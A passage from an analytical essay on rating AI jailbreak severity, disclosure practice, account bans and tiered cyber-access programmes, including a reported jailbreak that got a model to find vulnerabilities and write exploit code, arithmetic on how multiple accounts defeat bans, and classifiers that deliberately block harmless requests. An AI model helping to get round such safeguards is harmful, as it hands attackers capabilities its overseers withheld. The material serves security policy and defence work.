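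CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, shows the mismatch most clearly. It gives software flaws a score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much damage they allow. Version 3.1 measures the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), with each at 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high:

$$\text{impact}=1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A).$$

Log4Shell counts as high on all three, which gives 1 − 0.44³ ≈ 0.915, the maximum. It is also easy to exploit remotely, and its full score is 10.

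When a jailbreak gets a chat assistant to explain how to build a weapon, the attacker has not stolen private data, altered the provider's records or interrupted the service. The confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are therefore all 0, which makes the whole CVSS score 0. An assessor could count the failed safeguard as a loss of integrity, but the score would still not reflect what the attacker can do with the answer, which is the reason for having the safeguard.

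### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The obvious alternative is a severity scale made for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues, from a security practitioner's point of view, that if a type of security problem will never go away completely, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so that they can decide what to deal with first. The argument starts from the pessimism of the censorship proofs, but treats it as a normal condition of security work.

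Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale in July 2026, when it restored Claude Fable 5, which had been suspended after a reported jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only cyber misuse. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware.

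The framework gives a jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain is the most important one.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, with no redesign |
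| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it to run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores to get a final rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how low or high that rating can be.

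Two invented cases show why the framework needs this limit. In the first, a novice finds a jailbreak on a public forum and uses it to make a model flood a website with traffic until the site stops responding. The jailbreak has no other use, and criminals already sell this kind of attack cheaply. The jailbreak scores 0 for gain, 0 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery.

In the second case, a specialist team spends heavily on a jailbreak for a leading model. The jailbreak restores the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and, separately, to write malware, but an expert has to guide every session. It scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 0 for deployment and 0 for discovery.

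Both score 6 out of 12, though the second is clearly the more serious discovery. The ceiling on the first case keeps it from looking urgent just because it is popular, and the second has a floor that should prevent its difficulty from making it look trivial. If somebody turned the second jailbreak into a tool that a novice could use and posted it online, its deployment and discovery scores would both rise to 3 and its total to 12.

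The Forum stresses that a score of 0 does not mean anyone should ignore the jailbreak. The provider should handle the flooding attack through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. The discovery factor also allows a wider judgement of severity to include measurements of an attacker's costs, such as FAR.AI's estimates for four leading models.

### A rival formula and an earlier draft

The choice of factors can reverse the order of two jailbreaks. 0DIN, a bug bounty that Mozilla started in 2024, buys jailbreaks and rates them with a different formula, set out in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*:

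$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,BV+0.15\,BM+0.3\,RT+0.3\,FD).$$

BV is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and FD is the average quality of the successful outputs. For bounty reports, 0DIN caps the count at five companies and ten models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets RT to 0 if nobody can adapt the technique to other categories of content.

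Suppose the flooding jailbreak works on all ten models from all five companies, and the specialists' jailbreak works on one model but on every subject tested. If the outputs average 90% quality in both cases, 0DIN's formula gives the flooding jailbreak 6.7 and the specialists' jailbreak 6.35. The flooding jailbreak scores slightly higher because the formula measures how widely a technique works and has no term for what an attacker gains. The score is useful for finding weaknesses that many companies share, but much less useful for deciding which report could lead to a serious attack.

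Anthropic's July draft is much closer to the Forum's. It has nearly the same four factors, and a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a level that assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable, or if the provider has no fix in prospect because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model. The draft thus treats difficulty of repair as a reason to rate a jailbreak as more serious, although Google and OpenAI cited it as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from their bounties.

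Anthropic also has a particular reason to separate a jailbreak's severity from whether a bypass occurred. Its cyber classifiers for Fable 5 include a "safety margin", meaning they deliberately block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A user who evades the classifiers to get help with an ordinary security check has technically jailbroken the model, but Anthropic would have preferred to allow that help.

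### Why a rating can fall

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain how capability gain changes over time. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe because it would have given an attacker something new and very damaging. The same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain, since every scanner already detects the flaw.

CVSS treats time differently. The base score of a flaw stays the same unless someone corrects the assessment, and assessors use separate, optional measures to record whether attackers are exploiting it. Log4Shell still has a base score of 10, because a server that nobody has updated is as exposed as it was in 2021. (CVSS rates the flaw itself, while Anthropic's example rates a model's help in finding it.)

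The moving baseline is sensible for a company with more reports than its engineers can handle. Blocking help that any attacker can get elsewhere protects few people and may inconvenience defenders who need the same help. Anthropic therefore tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and is less strict about the rest.

A jailbreak's rating can fall without the public becoming safer. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and each model has a known jailbreak that unlocks the same dangerous ability. If assessors count what attackers can get from the other two jailbroken models as already available, each jailbreak adds nothing and scores 0. Each company then has a reason to delay fixing its own, although attackers would lose the ability if all three fixed theirs. The problem is realistic, since *Introducing the AI Security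 Leaderboard* reported hundreds of working jailbreaks on two companies' models.

The Forum could reduce this problem by specifying which tools belong in the baseline. It might count only what attackers can get without a jailbreak, or publish separate ratings for the single model and the whole market. This choice can move a jailbreak from the top of the scale to the bottom. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* called the choice of baseline for assessing dangerous capabilities an open question that might benefit from common industry practice.

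The two ends of the capability scale, as Tom's Hardware describes them, also use different baselines. For a score of 0, the jailbroken model is measured against other tools, while for a 3 it is measured against the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that removes all of a weak model's safeguards could therefore fit both descriptions, since it restores everything the model can do but gives an attacker nothing new. The Forum's emphasis on gain beyond existing tools suggests a score of 0, but a final version should specify how to score such cases.

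### Who should hear about a jailbreak, and when

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software's maker about a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix. The deadline pressures makers to act, and publication helps users protect themselves by installing the fix or giving up the product.

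Early publication is harder to defend for jailbreaks. Users of a chat assistant can't install a fix, and the people most at risk may never have used the assistant. Attackers can try a published prompt immediately. But the argument that publication puts pressure on providers still holds, because a provider that can keep every report private has less reason to fix problems quickly.

AI Frontiers' article complains that this lets developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is and decide for themselves how long a repair should take. One of its authors took part in FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, so the article reflects the experience of people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed way to describe severity, and hopes a common scale will let developers and governments discuss individual jailbreaks consistently.

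A scale will not settle every dispute, partly because disclosure changes the score. In Anthropic's draft, a technique can score 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score once it is public. The Forum's discovery factor has a similar effect. This makes sense for deciding how fast to act, since a secret technique threatens fewer people than a published one. But a provider could use the low rating to justify a delay, even when the rating is low only because the reporter has agreed to stay silent. A separate score without discoverability would give the reporter and the provider a steadier basis for agreeing on a deadline.

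A jailbreak that works on several companies' models also raises the question of who else should know. The Forum's members can warn one another through their sharing agreement, but the agreement does not bind other developers. A researcher who reports to one company therefore cannot assume that every affected developer will hear about the jailbreak. She could contact them all herself, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

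## 2026: limiting who may use a capability and responding to misuse

A leaked jailbreak does less harm if the provider can identify and stop the people using it. Providers therefore supplement their filters with measures that banks and online shops have long used against fraud. These can limit the damage even when a filter misinterprets a text.

### Measures around a filter

Suppose a customer keeps trying to trick the bookshop's assistant into naming the murderer, and the filter keeps catching her. Besides refusing each time, the shop could record every flag against her account, limit how many questions she may ask in a day, close the account after several flags, and train the filter on her wording. An identity check at sign-up makes a closed account harder to replace. With tiered access, the shop can let the assistant name the murderer to people who have a good reason to ask, such as the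 editor writing a study guide.

A rate limit slows an attacker's search for a jailbreak, though it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts might finish in an afternoon without a limit. At ten attempts a day he would need 100 days, during which somebody may notice him. Rapid retraining shortens the useful life of a jailbreak once the provider knows about it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced round-the-clock teams to deal with reports, and OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks it has already found don't start working again in new models.

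In Glukhov and colleagues' definition, a censorship mechanism takes one input, a string. These measures add a second, the account and its history. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Its monitoring also takes in more context for those users, which should help against misuse spread over several conversations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model, so it is still learned behaviour rather than a rule that a program enforces.

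### What a ban is worth

If each attempt independently has a probability p of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who can make 50 attempts without penalty has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose the provider flags every failed attempt and bans the account at the third flag. The attacker then fails only if his first three attempts all fail, so his chance of success drops to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. To match that without bans, the provider would need a filter that let through only 0.3% of attempts, about a sixteenth of the original rate.

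The gain depends on the attacker having only one account. With five accounts his chance is back up to 54%, and with 17 it is 93%. On average he needs seven accounts to get through once, so the ban costs him roughly the price of seven accounts, which is almost nothing if an account requires only an email address. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that people who distill a model, meaning they copy its abilities by collecting its answers, often use thousands of fake accounts.

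Bans also do less if attempts are correlated. Suppose one attacker in 20 has a method that always works and the other 19 never succeed. A test of single attempts would still measure a 5% success rate, but a ban would make no difference.

| Situation | Success with 50 attempts and no bans | Success with a ban at the third flag |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, one account | 92% | 14% |
| Independent attempts, 17 accounts | 92% | 93% |
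| One attacker in 20 has a method that always works | 5% | 5% |

An attacker with a working method never triggers a flag. He may have developed the method on other accounts or copied it from a forum. To catch him, the provider has to find the misuse some other way, for example by searching stored conversations after learning how the method works.

A strict ban can also affect honest users. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless chat in 1,000, someone who has 1,000 chats a year has an 8% chance of collecting three flags. The risk of a wrongful ban is higher for security researchers, whose work can resemble misuse. Resetting the count every month would lower the 8% to about 0.1%, but a patient attacker could then make two attempts a month without losing his account and would have a 71% chance of succeeding within a year. A provider can ease this trade-off by having a person review the flagged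 conversations before it closes an account, if it keeps the conversations and can pay the reviewers.

### The same request from different people

A request to find the weak points in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and the text can be identical. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a general argument from cases like this. Their example is a phishing email, which tries to trick the recipient into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the malicious part is usually the link or attachment, which the fraudster can add himself. They conclude that restrictions inside a model will either block a lot of useful work or fail to stop people who hide their purpose, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside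 the model, such as email scanners in the case of phishing.

This is close to Shumailov's suggestion that harm depends more on a person's intentions than on the content of a string, and it explains why better training alone won't settle many cases. The argument is less convincing for harms that nobody can intercept later. Email services can check messages before anyone reads them, but there is no comparable check between working instructions for a biological weapon and the person who follows them. A provider has good reason to withhold text that would be dangerous in almost any stranger's hands, even with an imperfect filter.

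The model still matters, because a jailbreak does more damage when the model is more capable. Although safety doesn't depend on the model alone, the model largely determines capability, and therefore how much protection the surrounding measures must provide.

A provider can also find out information that isn't available to the model, such as who the user is, where she works and what she has done before. Tiered access uses this information, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument quite well, although the provider still has to infer intentions from credentials.

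### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more. According to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's own documentation, the misuse classifiers monitored these partners' use but did not block it.

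The restriction had some independent support. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. When classifiers on Fable 5, the public version, detect a request about cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards. It stores all traffic on both models for 30 days and logs every time an employee views it. Anthropic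 doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but wants them to take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

The two releases differ in what a jailbreak can achieve. Outsiders could not jailbreak Mythos Preview because they could not send it messages. A program only had to check whether an account was on the list, much as in a system with Bell-LaPadula levels. But the public couldn't use the model at all, even for poetry or tax returns. With Fable 5, a program can still check whether an account is on the Mythos list, but a classifier has to decide which requests need that approval. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is therefore what security engineers call privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user obtains powers reserved for a higher tier.

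### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic describes the events in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and placed both models under export controls with immediate effect. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

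The government's version differs slightly. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official may have meant Fable 5, since the two are the same underlying model and Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to bypass. The official also said the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. So the jailbreak seems to have triggered the order, but the government already had doubts.

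Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The jailbreak would score very low on the capability-gain scale that Anthropic proposed in the same announcement. Anthropic had an interest in finding the jailbreak minor, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

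To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The fix took less than three weeks, but the new classifier flags more harmless programming work, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports.

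In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and allowed the public to use it to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. This permitted most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain in June. The change also helped reduce the cyber safeguards' interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because the provider's policy had changed, no filter could have determined from the text of a request that the answer would be forbidden in June and allowed in September.

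### Astra and the verification programmes

OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with its advanced cyber functions blocked, and at first gave those functions only to a small group of testers.

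OpenAI offers wider access through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks on one's own or a client's systems. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme into a three-tier programme, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The two lower tiers, Defense Access and Red Team Access, divide the work much as Blue and Red do, and the third is called Specialized Access. Each successive tier has less blocking and stricter identity and security requirements, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), and participants in every tier must let Anthropic retain their data.

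The table combines OpenAI's rules as of the end of November with Anthropic's from October. The descriptions of Anthropic's rules come from PyTorchKR's summary and Nexpanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Some conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams in companies, universities, government and infrastructure; open-source maintainers; individuals with a record of finding flaws | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Phishing-resistant login and no API keys by 15 December |
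| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests as well | Ransomware deployment and damage to physical systems stay blocked |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on Astra; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber |

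In September, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to Blue users, but by the end of November it offered them reduced refusals on Astra only inside an organisation that also had Red approval. Approval doesn't exempt anyone from data retention by default. It also has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak and the user or her software turns it on for a request. A verified person's everyday work therefore still runs under the normal safeguards, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

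GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber are separate models that ordinary accounts can't reach, so OpenAI can protect them with the kind of access check used for Mythos Preview. But Astra itself has Critical capabilities, and the public can send it any text, so OpenAI still depends on refusals and classifiers to keep those capabilities from most users.

### What verification costs

Monitoring requires records of conversations with an AI model, which may contain trade secrets, legal advice or medical details. Many business customers had contracts under which a provider stored nothing. Customers objected when Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for Fable 5, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic responded with a system in which customers keep the data in cloud storage they control and, by default, carry out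 any human review themselves. This protects confidentiality and should still help a company whose account has been hijacked. It seems weaker against misuse by the people running the company, since they would be reviewing themselves.

Restrictions also hinder legitimate researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refused many defenders' requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its limits on Astra would block some real defensive work. An independent researcher can apply for Blue but not for Red, however skilled she is. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. Rules like these favour large, well-documented institutions, partly because a provider can verify a bank more easily than a self-taught specialist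 in a country where it has no staff.

Verification also gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts. An API key, the string of characters that identifies software to a provider, works for anyone who copies it, which is a good reason for Anthropic to phase out API keys in its Defense tier. OpenAI makes individual Blue users log in with a physical key, because a thief can't copy one remotely. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. These checks don't depend on how a thief words his request, but they can't stop malware on an approved researcher's computer from sending requests in her name.

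Insiders are harder to deal with, because they pass every check. OpenAI's terms allow Daybreak only on systems the user owns or has permission to test, but the permission is usually a contract between two other companies, and the model cannot reliably confirm it. The provider has to rely on logs and on the insider's fear of losing his job or going to prison. With a model's help, one trusted person can now do a great deal, even if that person is dishonest. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) relays a claim by the contractor Booz Allen that a single analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

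### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works on an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for download. Users run the model on their own or rented machines, so the developer has no accounts to ban and no record of what they ask. Users can also delete any filter and weaken refusal training by training the model further.

How much this matters depends on how far behind open-weight models are. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put their lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If that held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, comparable abilities would have reached open-weight models between early August and early November. For Astra, released on 3 September, the same lag would mean January to April 2027. These dates are rough, because a lag measured across a set of tasks may not apply to a particular model's most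 advanced abilities.

The lag makes some restrictions look pointless. Kimi K2.7, from a family of open-weight models, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, so the ban on Fable 5 withheld little from attackers willing to use Kimi. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers think Daybreak's limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

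For abilities that no open-weight model has yet, tiered access still gives defenders a head start. Account checks may lengthen it by making it harder for developers to distill a restricted model's abilities into a model they can publish without safeguards. The benefit depends on how defenders use the time. Some of the participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but the participants did the counting, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired. It expects checking reports to become a bottleneck as models find more flaws. Any flaw still unrepaired when open-weight models catch up will be available to attackers whom no provider can identify or ban. The remaining protection will have to come from the places Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, such as the software that attackers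 target.
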